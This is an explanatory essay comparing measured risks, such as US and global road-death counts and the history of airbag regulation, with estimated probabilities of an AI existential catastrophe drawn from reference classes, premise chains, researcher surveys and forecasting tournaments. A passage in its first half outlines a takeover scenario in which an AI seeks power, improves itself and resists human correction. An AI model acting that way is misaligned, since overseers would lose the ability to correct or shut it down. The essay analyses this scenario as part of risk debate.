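# Is existential risk from AI speculative? The comparison with road deaths and other measured risks

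## What is in dispute

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the possibility that advanced AI systems will wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. The idea is decades old, but it entered mainstream politics only in 2023, when hundreds of scientists, executives and other public figures signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025), a commentary from the Washington think tank Brookings, describes policymakers as inclined to dismiss the concern as "overblown and speculative".

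Calling a risk speculative contrasts it with measured risks such as road deaths, which governments count every year. Two arguments draw on that contrast. The first is that safety work on an unlikely disaster can be worthwhile, just as airbags are worthwhile against an unlikely crash. The second is that nobody can yet study the risk of a system that nobody has built or clearly defined. Several words in both arguments have more than one meaning, and people who use them differently can argue for a long time without actually disagreeing.

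### Extinction, existential risk and the systems in question

Existential risk includes human extinction and any other permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Suppose that AI systems come to run every country's armies, courts, banks and power grids, and that people can never regain control of them by vote, strike or revolt. Everyone has enough to eat, and nobody dies because of the change. This would still be an existential catastrophe, because humanity would have permanently lost control over its own future, but it would not appear in mortality statistics.

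Not everyone uses the terms this way. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022), a guide for safety researchers, describes an existential risk as one that could curtail humanity's long-term potential, which covers the bloodless takeover. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that the philosopher Toby Ord includes permanent collapse and inescapable dystopia, but they propose using the term mainly for extinction because most of the public debate is about that. They also find that people on both sides use "catastrophic", "extreme" and "existential" interchangeably.

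A comparison with road deaths has to distinguish extinction from a permanent loss of control that kills nobody. Road crashes and extinction can both be measured by the number of people killed. Because that measure doesn't apply to a loss of control without deaths, anyone comparing it with road deaths would first have to decide how bad it is.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches humans across most cognitive tasks. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all of them. Definitions of AGI vary in strictness. Bengio's *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* requires the ability of a human expert on basically any cognitive task, excluding physical work, while Swoboda and colleagues require good performance, similar to that of humans, across a wide range of tasks. A system could meet the second definition but not the first,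 so people could disagree about whether it was AGI.

### Two meanings of probability

*A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research* (2025), from MIRI, a research institute that works on AI risk, puts the average American's yearly risk of dying in a car crash at roughly 1 in 10,000. Figures like this come from dividing the number of deaths in a year by the number of people, and they can be tested against the next year's deaths. Out of a million average Americans, about a hundred should die in crashes. If three hundred do, either the figure was wrong or the roads have become more dangerous.

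This is probability as a frequency. It describes a group of cases (a reference class) more than any one person in it. A sober driver who rarely leaves town, for example, also belongs to other groups, with other rates. A measured risk is one whose probability comes from a count of past events. Even a measured risk involves some judgement, because we have to assume that next year will resemble the years in the count, but for road deaths that is usually safe to assume.

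There are no past cases to count when estimating the risk of an event that has never happened. When the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven, the previous twenty-four shuttle flights had all returned safely. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (Price 2023) recounts that NASA's management told the commission of inquiry it aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000, while the engineers whom the physicist Richard Feynman surveyed put the risk at about 1 in 100 launches. The flight record could not settle which figure was right, because a clean record was likely under either. The probability of twenty-four safe flights in a row was 0.99²⁴, or about 79%, if the true risk was 1 in 100, and almost 100% if it was 1 in 100,000.

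The engineers' figure was a degree of belief, a measure of how strongly someone expects an event given what they know. Such a figure need not be arbitrary. Some engineers knew how cold weather affected the seals on the booster rockets, and anyone who learned this should have thought a failure more likely. One can also test a forecaster over many predictions by checking whether the events they called 10% likely happened about one time in ten. Forecasts of human extinction cannot be tested this way, because extinction can happen only once and nobody would survive to check them.

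An estimated risk is one whose probability comes from judgement or a model because there are no past events to count. Extinction caused by AI is an estimated risk. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist and one of the most prominent people to warn of it, accepts this. In his view, the only numbers available are subjective probabilities, from individuals or polls of experts, and they cannot drive policy on their own, though he thinks they still deserve some weight. *Red teaming existential risk from AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, goes further and recommends that readers dismiss long-range forecasts that come with low confidence.

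### Three senses of "speculative"

Someone who calls a risk speculative may mean that the harm has never happened, that the system that would cause it does not exist, or that nobody has tested the causal chain from the system to the harm. Any one of these can be true without the other two.

A risk can be called speculative because the system involved does not exist yet, because the harm has never happened, or because no one has established how the harm would come about. A car model that is still being designed does not exist, but very many people have died in cars, and engineers know what a sudden stop does to a human body. On the night before *Challenger*'s launch, the shuttle existed, and engineers at Thiokol, the company that supplied its seals, had data on how the seals behaved in the cold. One of them, Roger Boisjoly, had warned his managers in a memo six months earlier, but no shuttle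 had yet been lost. When there is a cluster of cancers downstream of a factory, the factory and the patients are real, but the claim that the factory caused the cancers is speculative until someone traces the route from the discharge pipe to the tumours.

Extinction from AI has no past cases. Whether it would also require a system that does not yet exist depends on the scenario. Swoboda and colleagues distinguish two. In the first, people use AI to make weapons such as engineered pathogens, or an AI system causes an accident. This scenario does not require AGI, and a human can supply the malice. In the second, which gets more attention, an AI system pursues its own goals against human interests, and this usually presupposes AGI or superintelligence. The objection that the system does not exist is therefore much stronger against the scenario of runaway goals than against the scenario of misuse.

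Swoboda and colleagues set out the runaway story roughly as follows. People find it hard to specify exactly what they want a system to do. Whatever goal the system ends up with, staying switched on and gathering resources will help it get there, so it will tend to seek both. It improves its own abilities, perhaps quickly, until they exceed human ones. When people notice that it is not doing what they meant and try to correct it, it resists, and by then it is capable enough to win. Someone could find the early steps convincing and the later ones far-fetched. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* disputes this argument, calling extinction by a rogue AI "extremely unlikely" on the grounds that it depends on dubious assumptions about how life, intelligence, technology and society develop over the long term.

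*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) provides some evidence about which of these complaints divides people. It used several language models to extract the reasoning from interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast, which has had many guests from AI. It found 209 conclusions about existential risk, 106 of them pessimistic and 87 optimistic, and compared the premises behind opposing pairs. The two sides disagreed about forecasts and about what causes what, but rarely about current facts. For example, Yann LeCun, one of the best-known sceptics, and Roman Yampolskiy, who thinks that nobody can control a superintelligence for ever, agree on the present state of the technology and agree that extinction would be unacceptable. They disagree about how fast capabilities will arrive and whether people could recover from a failure.

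One podcast's guests are not a representative sample of experts, and the models did most of the sorting, with two human coders checking the results for thirty speakers. Still, if the pattern holds more widely, the dispute is more about the untested causal chain than about the lack of past cases, which nobody contests.

### The airbag argument

The argument from airbags goes like this:

1. For any one driver, a fatal crash in a given year is unlikely.
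2. Fitting airbags is worthwhile all the same, because a crash can kill and an airbag makes death less likely.
3. So the fact that a disaster is unlikely does not, by itself, rule out safety work against it.
4. An existential catastrophe from AI may be unlikely too, and it would do vastly more harm than a crash.
5. So safety work on AI can be worthwhile even if a catastrophe is unlikely.

Price defends the underlying principle that the worse a failure would be, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. His examples are icebergs, aircraft and the shuttle. He adds that people who would dismiss the risk therefore bear a heavier burden of proof than people who raise it. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* likewise says that preparation is valuable even for new and improbable disasters.

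The argument concludes only that the proposed work "can be worthwhile", and its first three steps only remove an objection. Showing that the work is worthwhile would require knowing roughly how likely the catastrophe is, how much the work would reduce that likelihood, and what else the money could do. Price's principle does not supply those figures either. Under it, people should take a risk seriously, which is much less demanding than paying to reduce it.

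The most alarmed people do not make this argument either. *Are you saying we need provably safe AI?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, rejects the comparison and likens the situation to a car heading for a cliff, not a car with faulty airbags. For a reader who believes that, the discussion of small probabilities is irrelevant. Bengio does not think the probability is tiny, but he argues as a fallback that the stakes would demand attention even if it were low.

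### The argument from an unbuilt, undefined system

The opposing argument is about what anyone can know:

1. AGI and superintelligence do not exist, and nobody has a credible design for either.
2. Nobody has defined them clearly enough to say what such a system would be like.
3. To study the risk of a system, a researcher needs the system itself, a design for it, or at least a clear definition of it.
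4. So nobody can yet study the risk of AGI or superintelligence.

The part about design comes mainly from LeCun. In a public exchange reproduced as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, he said that without "a hint of a beginning of a design" the participants were arguing about the sex of angels, a proverbial example of a pointless dispute. *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety* quotes a comment in which he used the same image and asked for a "semi credible design". Fortune (2023) reports his comparison with asking in 1930 how to make a turbojet safe.

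The psychologist Steven Pinker makes the objection about definition. In a conversation with the computer scientist Stuart Russell, published by the Future of Life Institute, he called the concept of superintelligence obscure and said that in many discussions one could replace the word with "magic" without changing the sense. A working design would answer LeCun's objection, but Pinker could still ask what it means for the machine to be more intelligent than a person, because he doubts that both can be placed on a single scale.

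People also draw different conclusions from these premises. Bengio reports the argument that there is no need to regulate against the risks of AGI, because it has not arrived and nobody can know what it will look like. This policy conclusion requires a further step, since a government might decide to wait on a risk that researchers can study well, or to act on one that they can barely study.

### Who holds which view

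Bengio, Russell and Geoffrey Hinton are the best-known scientists who want serious work on the risk now. Hinton, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Bengio and LeCun, told an interviewer that AI wiping out humanity was "not inconceivable", according to Digital Trends' *AI pioneer says fears of existential threat are overblown*. LeCun, Andrew Ng and Melanie Mitchell are on the other side. Ng, an AI researcher, reputedly compared the worry to fretting about overpopulation on Mars, according to Brookings. In his letter *Existential Risk?*, he endorses the view that each new technology sets off a predictable moral panic. Swoboda and colleagues quote Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, as telling *El País* in 2024 that the claim that AI could destroy humanity was "very unlikely and speculative".

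These sceptics have different objections. LeCun objects that there is no system to examine. Mitchell, at least in that interview, disputes the causal chain, because she does not believe that a superintelligent system would fail to care about human values. She could still hold that view after someone had built such a system.

The two arguments can also both be sound. A sceptic can accept the points about cars and airbags and reply that carmakers knew what a crash was, whereas nobody knows enough about AGI to say whether a catastrophe is likely, unlikely or impossible. Showing that researchers can study AGI in advance would also not show that the work is worth its cost. Bengio, summing up the exchange between Russell and LeCun, suggested that they disagreed partly about how much risk to tolerate, since LeCun might be content with 99.9% confidence that people can make such systems share human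 values, and Russell would not accept the remaining risk.

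## How road deaths are measured and why airbags were built

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) counts road deaths in the United States through the Fatality Analysis Reporting System, a census of fatal crashes with data going back to 1975. According to NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026), the census includes a crash if it involves a motor vehicle on a public road and someone dies of it within 30 days. Pedestrians and cyclists count as well as people in vehicles. The entries draw on police crash reports, death certificates and other records.

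The total number of road deaths depends on which deaths are counted. *Preliminary Semiannual Estimates*, from the non-profit National Safety Council, puts deaths in the first half of 2026 at 18,460. NHTSA's press release *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities* gives 16,750 for the same six months. The Council's figure is about 10% higher, mostly because it includes victims who die up to a year after the crash and crashes in places such as driveways and car parks. The Council also compares its estimates with official mortality figures from death certificates, so its total does not rest on police reports alone.

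The newest figures are always provisional. NHTSA counted 39,254 deaths for 2024. Its figure for 2025, 36,640, is a projection from monthly state counts and an early-notification scheme, which are both available sooner than the full census. Statisticians scale these sources based on how closely they have matched the census in the past. They will replace the projection when the police reports are in, and such revisions are usually small.

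### Filling the gaps in the world count

Many countries have no such census, though the World Health Organization (WHO) also uses the 30-day definition. *The impact on public health*, part of the World Road Association (PIARC) road-safety manual, reports that crash data are incomplete in many countries and that the WHO's estimates for poorer ones sometimes far exceed the official counts.

The correction works roughly as follows. Where a country registers at least 80% of its deaths, the WHO can start from the register. It then fits a statistical model to the countries with good registers, relating road deaths to population and to features such as national income, road density and whether the government encourages walking and cycling. In simplified form:

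expected deaths = population × exp(b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …)

Each x is a feature of the country, and each b is a weight chosen to make the formula fit the well-documented countries as closely as possible. Statisticians then put in the features of a country with a poor register to estimate its deaths.

Governments reported about 620,000 road deaths worldwide for 2013, while the WHO estimated 1.25 million, according to slides on the method published by the International Transport Forum, an intergovernmental body. The two figures were close in Europe, where governments reported about 70,000 deaths and the WHO estimated about 80,000. In Africa, governments reported about 70,000 and the WHO estimated 250,000.

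About half of that year's world total consisted of deaths that no government had reported. The risk is still measured, because the model fills gaps in a count of real deaths, and a country that improves its register can find out how wrong the model was. But the count is inexact. WHO's *Road deaths fall by 21% globally but stronger action is needed* (2026) gives 1.16 million deaths for 2025, down from the 1.19 million for 2021 in WHO's *Global status report on road safety 2023* (2023). A rival project, the Global Burden of Disease study, estimated 1.34 million for 2023, according to HealthDay (2026). The gap between 1.16 and 1.34 million is nearly five times the number of people who die on American roads in a year.

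### The yearly chance per person, and why it is stable

In the United States, 36,640 road deaths among about 340 million people work out to a yearly risk of roughly 1 in 9,300 for the average person, close to the 1 in 10,000 that MIRI used. Worldwide, 1.16 million deaths among about 8.2 billion people work out to about 1 in 7,100, or about 1 in 6,000 using the Global Burden of Disease total.

These averages cover very different situations. WHO's *Road traffic injuries* (2026) puts 92% of deaths in low- and middle-income countries, which have around 60% of the vehicles. More than half of the dead worldwide were walking, cycling or riding a motorcycle, and a car airbag would have done little for most of them. Deaths can also be measured per mile driven. In 2025 the US rate was 1.10 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles, or one for every 91 million miles.

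The number of Americans who will die on the road next year is fairly easy to predict, even though nobody can say who they will be. Using the previous year's total as the prediction for each year from 2015 to 2025 would have given an average error of just under 5%, based on NHTSA's table. The largest error would have been in 2021, when deaths rose by 10.8%.

Part of the reason is statistical. When many rare events happen more or less independently, the random variation in their total is about the square root of the total. For 36,640 deaths that is about 190, or half of 1%, though the variation is actually a little larger because one crash can kill several people. Random variation is a much larger share of a small total. Wyoming's deaths rose 16%, from 107 in 2024 to an estimated 124 in 2025, which could easily be chance. The national fall of about 2,600 in the same year is far too large to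 be chance, so something about driving must have changed.

The total number of road deaths is also fairly steady because roads, cars and habits usually change slowly. When they change fast, as they did in the pandemic, the total moves too. Slow changes can also partly offset each other. *WHO new data*, from the road-assessment charity iRAP, reports that deaths per person worldwide fell by 21% between 2011 and 2025, but the number of deaths fell by only 9% because the population grew. Over a longer period, the Associated Press (2026) reports that Global Burden of Disease researchers found that the death rate fell by more than 30% between 1990 and 2023.

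### What happens in a crash, and how to test for it

When a car hits a wall, the car stops and the people inside keep moving until something stops them. Their injuries depend largely on how abruptly they stop. If a body slows evenly from speed v over a distance d, its deceleration is v²/2d. At 30 miles per hour (13.4 metres per second), a head that stops within 5 centimetres against a hard dashboard undergoes about 180 g, or 180 times the acceleration of gravity, compared with about 23 g over 40 centimetres of cushion. Real crashes are more complicated, but the calculation shows why an airbag can work. It gives the head and chest more distance to stop, and it spreads the force over more of the body.

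Engineers could test the idea without hurting anyone, by driving a car into a rigid barrier at 30 miles per hour with an instrumented dummy in the front seat. Standard 208, the federal rule on protecting people in crashes, came to set limits on what the dummy's sensors could record. The chest could not exceed 60 g, except for spikes of under three thousandths of a second, and neither thigh bone could bear more than 2,250 pounds of force. For the head, the standard used the head injury criterion (HIC):

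HIC = the largest value of (t₂ − t₁) × (average acceleration between t₁ and t₂)^2.5

Time is in seconds and acceleration is in g. The score is the highest value the formula gives for any interval in the crash. From the 1980s, that interval could last no more than 36 thousandths of a second, and the score had to be 1,000 or less. A steady 60 g for 36 thousandths of a second is roughly at the limit. For half that time, the limit allowed about 79 g. The exponent of 2.5 reflects the finding that a hard, brief blow does more damage than a gentle, long one with the same change in speed.

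Researchers had derived limits like these from experiments on cadavers, animals and volunteers. A person could survive a crash that scored above 1,000 or die in one that scored below it, because people differ and a dummy is only a rough copy of a human body. But another laboratory could crash the same model of car and expect a similar score, and engineers could measure an airbag's effect by running the test with and without it.

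### The fight over Standard 208

Despite the test results, it took almost thirty years to settle whether the law should require airbags. Justice White (1983) recounts the first half of that period in his opinion for the Supreme Court in *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n of U.S., Inc. v. State Farm*. Congress gave the government power over the design of cars in 1966, when much of the technology for making them safer was undeveloped or untested. The original Standard 208, in 1967, simply required seat belts. Too few people wore them, so the Department of Transportation turned to "passive" restraints, which protect people without any action on their part. The two kinds were the airbag and a belt that fastened itself when the door closed.

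The Department of Transportation proposed to require passive restraints in 1969, and in 1972 it set a deadline of August 1975. Until then, carmakers could instead fit a device that stopped the car from starting until the front-seat occupants had buckled up. Most carmakers chose the device, but drivers hated it, and in 1974 Congress barred the Department from requiring it. In 1976 the Secretary, William Coleman, found passive restraints technically and economically feasible but suspended the requirement because he expected the public to resist. He proposed a trial with up to 500,000 cars. His successor, Brock Adams, thought the trial unnecessary and in 1977 ordered passive restraints in all new cars by the 1984 model year.

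By then some cars with airbags and automatic belts were on the road. From that experience NHTSA estimated in 1977 that passive restraints could prevent about 12,000 deaths and more than 100,000 serious injuries a year. In 1980 its estimate was 9,000 lives.

The Reagan administration cancelled the requirement in 1981. It did not claim that airbags had failed. NHTSA had assumed in 1977 that 60% of new cars would have airbags, but carmakers now planned to put automatic belts in about 99% of them, mostly belts that owners could detach and leave detached. The agency put the cost at about $1 billion and said that it could no longer count on enough benefit to justify it. If the rule had saved 9,000 lives a year, even a fresh billion every year would have come to about $110,000 per life. If everyone unhooked the belts, the money would have bought nothing. (Airbags in every car would have cost more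 than the belts did.)

The argument therefore depended on how drivers would behave. The Court of Appeals took 13 percentage points as the rise in belt use needed for the standard to pay for itself, and NHTSA said it could not reliably predict a rise of even 5. Surveys had found that drivers with automatic belts used them more than twice as often as drivers with ordinary ones, but the cars in those surveys would not start until the belt was fastened, and the people who had chosen to buy those cars were not typical.

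The insurer State Farm challenged the cancellation and won in 1983. All nine justices agreed that NHTSA had acted arbitrarily by dropping the whole requirement without considering a rule for airbags alone. Five of them, including White, also held that the agency had dismissed automatic belts too quickly. White accepted that an agency may decline to issue a safety standard, or withdraw one, because it is seriously uncertain whether the standard will work. But he said the agency must explain what the available evidence shows, and generally why it is acting before looking for more, rather than simply citing "substantial uncertainty".

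The ruling sent the matter back to NHTSA without requiring airbags. A new version of the standard, issued in 1984, phased in passive restraints from the 1987 model year, according to a Justice Department brief in a later airbag case. Carmakers could still choose belts instead of airbags until Congress ended that choice with a 1991 law, which required front airbags in all new cars from September 1997 and in light trucks a year later.

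### How many lives airbags save

According to White, 46,300 Americans died in motor vehicle accidents in 1982, about 1 in 5,000 of the population. The annual risk of dying this way is now little more than half that. Airbags don't account for all of the drop, because over the same decades more people began to wear seat belts, fewer drove drunk, and cars and roads improved in other ways.

*Fatality Reduction by Air Bags* (1996), by Charles Kahane of NHTSA, estimated how many deaths airbags prevented by comparing frontal crashes with other crashes. Front airbags protect people mainly in frontal crashes and do little in others. As an invented example, suppose that in one car model without airbags, 100 drivers died in frontal crashes for every 100 who died in side and rear impacts. After the carmaker added airbags, the figure was 70 for every 100. Better roads or more careful drivers should have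 reduced both kinds of death, so the drop suggests that airbags prevented about 30% of frontal deaths. The study found that airbags reduced driver deaths by about 30% in head-on impacts and 11% across all crashes.

To turn an effectiveness figure into lives saved, suppose that an airbag prevents 11% of deaths and that 890 people died in cars that had one. Without airbags, 1,000 would have died (890 divided by 0.89), so the airbags saved 110. NHTSA did this kind of calculation for each year, allowing for seat position and belt use, and estimated that front airbags saved 50,457 lives from 1987 to 2017. Nobody can identify which survivors were saved by an airbag, so the number is inferred from the people who died, and it depends on whether frontal crashes can be fairly compared with other crashes.

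NHTSA estimated that airbags saved 2,790 lives in 2017, less than a quarter of the 12,000 a year it had forecast forty years earlier. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the forecast covered automatic belts as well as airbags and was made when few Americans wore seat belts. By 2017 about 90% did, and an airbag adds less protection for someone wearing a belt. Still, the gap is large enough to suggest that crash tests and a few years of early use were much better evidence that airbags would help than of how much they would help.

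### The people airbags killed

An airbag has to fill before the occupant reaches the dashboard, so it inflates with enough force to kill someone who is already close to it. An infant in a rear-facing seat on the passenger side has its head just in front of the bag. A child without a belt slides forward when the driver brakes and may be against the dashboard at the moment of impact. NHTSA attributed more than 290 deaths between 1990 and 2008 to front airbags that inflated in low-speed crashes, most of which would otherwise have been considered survivable. More than half of those killed were children.

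The test had contributed to this. The standard required the airbag to protect an unbelted dummy the size of an average man in a crash at 30 miles per hour, which took a powerful inflator. The test didn't include a child-sized dummy in the passenger seat, so a car could pass with a good score and still be dangerous to a six-year-old.

NHTSA's investigators found out that airbags were killing children by examining individual crashes in which a child had died although the car was only slightly damaged. Kahane's 1996 analysis also found that adult passengers benefited from airbags, but children under 13 were more likely to die in cars with a passenger airbag than in cars without one. An average over all passengers would have hidden the harm to children, because airbags saved more adults than they killed children.

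The agency responded with warning labels and advice to put children in the back seat. In March 1997 it let carmakers use a less demanding test for the unbelted dummy so that they could fit weaker airbags, and many did for the 1998 model year. A rule issued in 2000 and phased in from September 2003 added tests with dummies representing a small woman, an infant, and children of three and six. Carmakers could meet it with sensors that switch the airbag off for a child, or with an airbag that opens gently enough to be safe. Nearly nine in ten of the roughly 290 deaths happened in cars built before the 1998 model year.

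### What the engineers had

The engineers and regulators behind the airbag knew from crash counts how many people died each year, and they could later compare deaths in cars with and without airbags. They also knew how crashes injured people, so they had reason to expect airbags to help before anyone had bought one.

Third, they had a repeatable test, with a dummy and a pass mark that carmakers and regulators could both check. Fourth, they had feedback from airbags in use, which corrected the other three. This feedback lowered the estimate of lives saved and revealed a danger that the standard test had missed.

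When the Department of Transportation proposed passive restraints in 1969, it had only part of the evidence on airbags. The death toll was well known and the mechanics of a crash were understood, but researchers were still working out the crash-test dummies and injury limits, and no carmaker had yet sold the public a car with an airbag. Evidence from real crashes could come only after somebody had decided to put airbags in cars, and NHTSA learned most of what it did about the danger to children after millions of families had bought them.

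## How people estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe

There is no equivalent of crash counts or crash tests for an AI catastrophe, so people estimate its probability by looking at past events that seem similar, breaking a catastrophe scenario into steps, polling AI researchers, or having forecasters debate each other. Their estimates range from about 0.01% to 70%. They differ partly because people disagree about AI and partly because they estimate the probability of different events over different periods.

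### Reference classes

A forecaster can start from past events that resemble the arrival of superhuman AI and count how often they ended badly. Freitas-Groff used this method in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* in 2023 to estimate the probability of human extinction by 2070. He grouped dozens of counts into classes and drew a separate estimate from each class.

| Reference class | What he counted | Range | Weighted average |
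|---|---|---|---|
| Known threats to humanity | Asteroids, supernovas, bioterrorism and others | 0 to 0.056% | 0.005% |
| Newly intelligent species | Animals that died out after a more capable species arrived | 0 to 67% | 6.7% |
| Threatening inventions | Past inventions that could have looked dangerous | 0.6% to 6.3% | 3.9% |
| Current AI systems | Serious incidents so far, extrapolated to eight billion deaths | 0 to 0.1% | 0.07% |
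| Defective products | Recalls of cars, drugs and meat | 0 to 58.5% | 2.3% |

The highest average is more than a thousand times the lowest. Comparing AI to asteroids gives a negligible risk, while comparing it to the arrival of humans among the large mammals gives a serious one.

The figure for inventions shows how much judgement goes into even a simple count. No invention has wiped out humanity, so the raw rate is zero, which would be overconfident after so few cases. Freitas-Groff uses a standard statistical correction that adds half an extinction and one extra case to the record:

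estimated chance = 0.5 / (n + 1)

Here n is the number of past inventions that looked threatening. The chance is 6.25% if there were 7 and 0.6% if there were 81. These results are close to the two ends of his range, so most of the difference between the ends comes from deciding which inventions looked threatening. Another common correction, which adds one extinction and two cases, nearly doubles both results.

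The result also depends on the method of averaging. For newly intelligent species, the ordinary weighted average is 6.7%, but the geometric average, which gives very small values more influence, is 0.5%. Depending on choices like these, Freitas-Groff's estimate for extinction by 2070 ranges from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. He also estimates that AI would control between 5% and 60% of the resources people now control, so on his figures a large loss of human control is much more likely than extinction.

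Freitas-Groff calls this a "non-speculative case for concern", and it does rest on recorded events, but those events were not AI catastrophes. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), object that we cannot learn from extinct animals and past industrial accidents whether anyone will build a superintelligence or lose control of it. Counting human extinctions is also a problem, because anyone alive to count would find none, however dangerous the past had been.

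Freitas-Groff presents his figures as a starting point, which seems right. They are mainly useful for showing which comparison a person is relying on. A person can get a high figure from his data only by giving a lot of weight to what humans did to other species.

### Chains of premises

Another approach is to write down every step between the present and a catastrophe, give each step a probability, and multiply. The best-known example is by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). Each of his probabilities assumes that the steps before it have already happened:

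1. By 2070, people can affordably build AI systems that are highly capable, make plans and understand how to gain power (65%).
2. There are strong incentives to build and use them (80%).
3. It is much harder to build systems that do not seek power in unintended ways than to build attractive ones that do (40%).
4. Some of the systems in use seek power in ways that cause more than a trillion dollars of damage (65%).
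5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power (40%).
6. That loss is an existential catastrophe (95%).

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051, or about 5%

The total changes in proportion to each factor. Someone who gives the third step an 80% chance gets a total of 10%, and someone who gives the fifth step only 10% gets 1.3%. Raising each of the first five factors by ten percentage points gives 12%, and lowering each by ten points gives 1.8%, so two people could agree fairly closely about every step and still differ more than sixfold about the risk. Someone certain that the systems in the first step will exist by 2070 would replace 65% with 100% and get 7.9%.

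Carlsmith later raised his total to about 10%. *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an entry in an essay contest about AI forecasts, found no published account of which factors he had changed. Its author put similar steps to 42 volunteers, this time with no deadline and on the assumption that somebody does invent AGI. The product of their average answers was 18.7%. Among the 14 who described themselves as at least marginally expert, it was 29.6%. When the same people gave the overall probability directly, the averages were higher, at 23.2% and 39.1%. (One possible reason is that people who split a story into steps forget that each step becomes more likely once the earlier ones have happened.)

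The essay's best estimate is nevertheless 1.6%, because it takes into account how much the answers vary as well as their averages. Suppose a catastrophe requires two steps, each with either a 90% or a 10% chance, but we don't know which. The four possible combinations are equally likely and give total risks of 81%, 9%, 9% and 1%. The average is 25%, but the risk is below 10% in three of the four cases. The effect is stronger with six uncertain steps, because a single low probability makes the whole product low.

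This does not show that 18.7% was a mistake. If the steps vary independently, the average over all combinations is still 18.7%, which is the right figure for someone who has to place one bet without knowing which combination is true. But the essay does show that a middling average can arise when the world is probably fairly safe but might be very dangerous. It recommends finding out which is true, for instance by studying how hard it is to make an AI system share human aims.

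Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, list four ways humanity could survive. Scientific barriers might stop AI from becoming extremely powerful, or governments might ban the research. Failing that, powerful systems might have goals that don't lead them to destroy humanity, or people might reliably detect and disable the ones that do. Only one of these has to work, so the chance of destruction is the chance that all four fail. If each has an even chance of failing once the previous ones have failed, the risk is 0.5⁴, or about 6%. For the risk to be below 1 in 1,000, with the same chance for each, a person has to be more than 82% confident that each would work if the previous ones failed.

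Estimating the four probabilities separately and then multiplying them would be wrong, because the failure of one protection makes the failure of another more likely. For example, if companies are racing too hard for a ban to hold, they may also neglect the monitoring.

Cappelen and his co-authors think their approach puts the burden of proof on sceptics, who have to explain which protection will work. They argue that a ban would need worldwide agreement even though everyone has an interest in the benefits, and that oversight would have to become more reliable as systems became more powerful. A sceptic could fairly reply that being unable to tell a detailed survival story is weak evidence of danger. The three philosophers look ahead a few thousand years and count near-extinction and the loss of human autonomy as failures to survive, so a figure from their model is not comparable with Carlsmith's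 estimate of the risk by 2070.

### Surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has run four surveys since 2016 of people who publish at leading AI venues. Its most quoted question is how likely future AI advances are to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". In 2023 the median answer was 5% and the mean 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). AI Impacts repeated the survey in December 2024 but didn't publish the results until September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, puts the new median at 10% and the mean at 18.3%.

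The median doubled, but the mean barely rose. One explanation is that many people who are unsure pick a round number, so the median can jump from 5% to 10% without a large change in opinion. Researchers also disagree widely. Hanania notes in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that a quarter of them gave 1% or less and a quarter gave 25% or more. The question also covers permanent disempowerment, so none of these figures is a probability of extinction alone.

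Between 41% and 51% of respondents to AI Impacts' 2023 survey put the chance of a catastrophe above 10%, depending on the wording of the question, according to IFLScience's *Many Artificial Intelligence Researchers Think There's A Chance AI Could Destroy Humanity*. A version that asked only about the next hundred years had the same median answer as the version with no time limit. Respondents may have thought that a catastrophe would come within a century if it came at all, or they may have paid little attention to the time limit.

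Wording has a much larger effect on answers about when AI will arrive. In the latest survey, the researchers gave even odds that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. For the full automation of every occupation, which sounds nearly the same, the date was 2098. AI Impacts does not know why the gap is so wide. Since two similar questions produced dates 56 years apart, the researchers' answers about extinction probably deserve wide margins of error too. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, lists framing among the weaknesses of expert surveys. Critics in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* object that the risk question itself promotes the idea of an AI apocalypse.

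A low response rate adds to the doubt. AI Impacts invited 19,874 people and received 2,052 responses, about 10%. If the people who didn't respond would have given an average of 5%, the average for the whole group would be 6.3% instead of 18.3%. Nobody knows what they would have said, and they could also have been more worried than those who replied. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues checked the 2023 round for such a bias by comparing response rates across groups of researchers, and found that most were similar. This makes bias from differences between those groups less likely, but worried researchers in every group may still have been keener to reply.

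Average estimates can depend heavily on who is asked. Before a public event at Harvard on existential risk from AI, the audience's mean estimate was 50.5%, on a question adapted from the AI Impacts survey. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* attributes the difference from that survey's results partly to who chose to attend.

*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 models from 33 developers answered the AI Impacts question. Letting the models reason for longer barely changed their estimates but widened the range of uncertainty. Models learn from text that includes the published estimates and the arguments about them, so their agreement with human experts is not independent evidence.

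### Forecasting tournaments

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament in late 2022. It recruited AI experts and "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of predicting events such as elections and wars. Participants made estimates, then spent months trying to persuade one another, and could earn money for doing it well.

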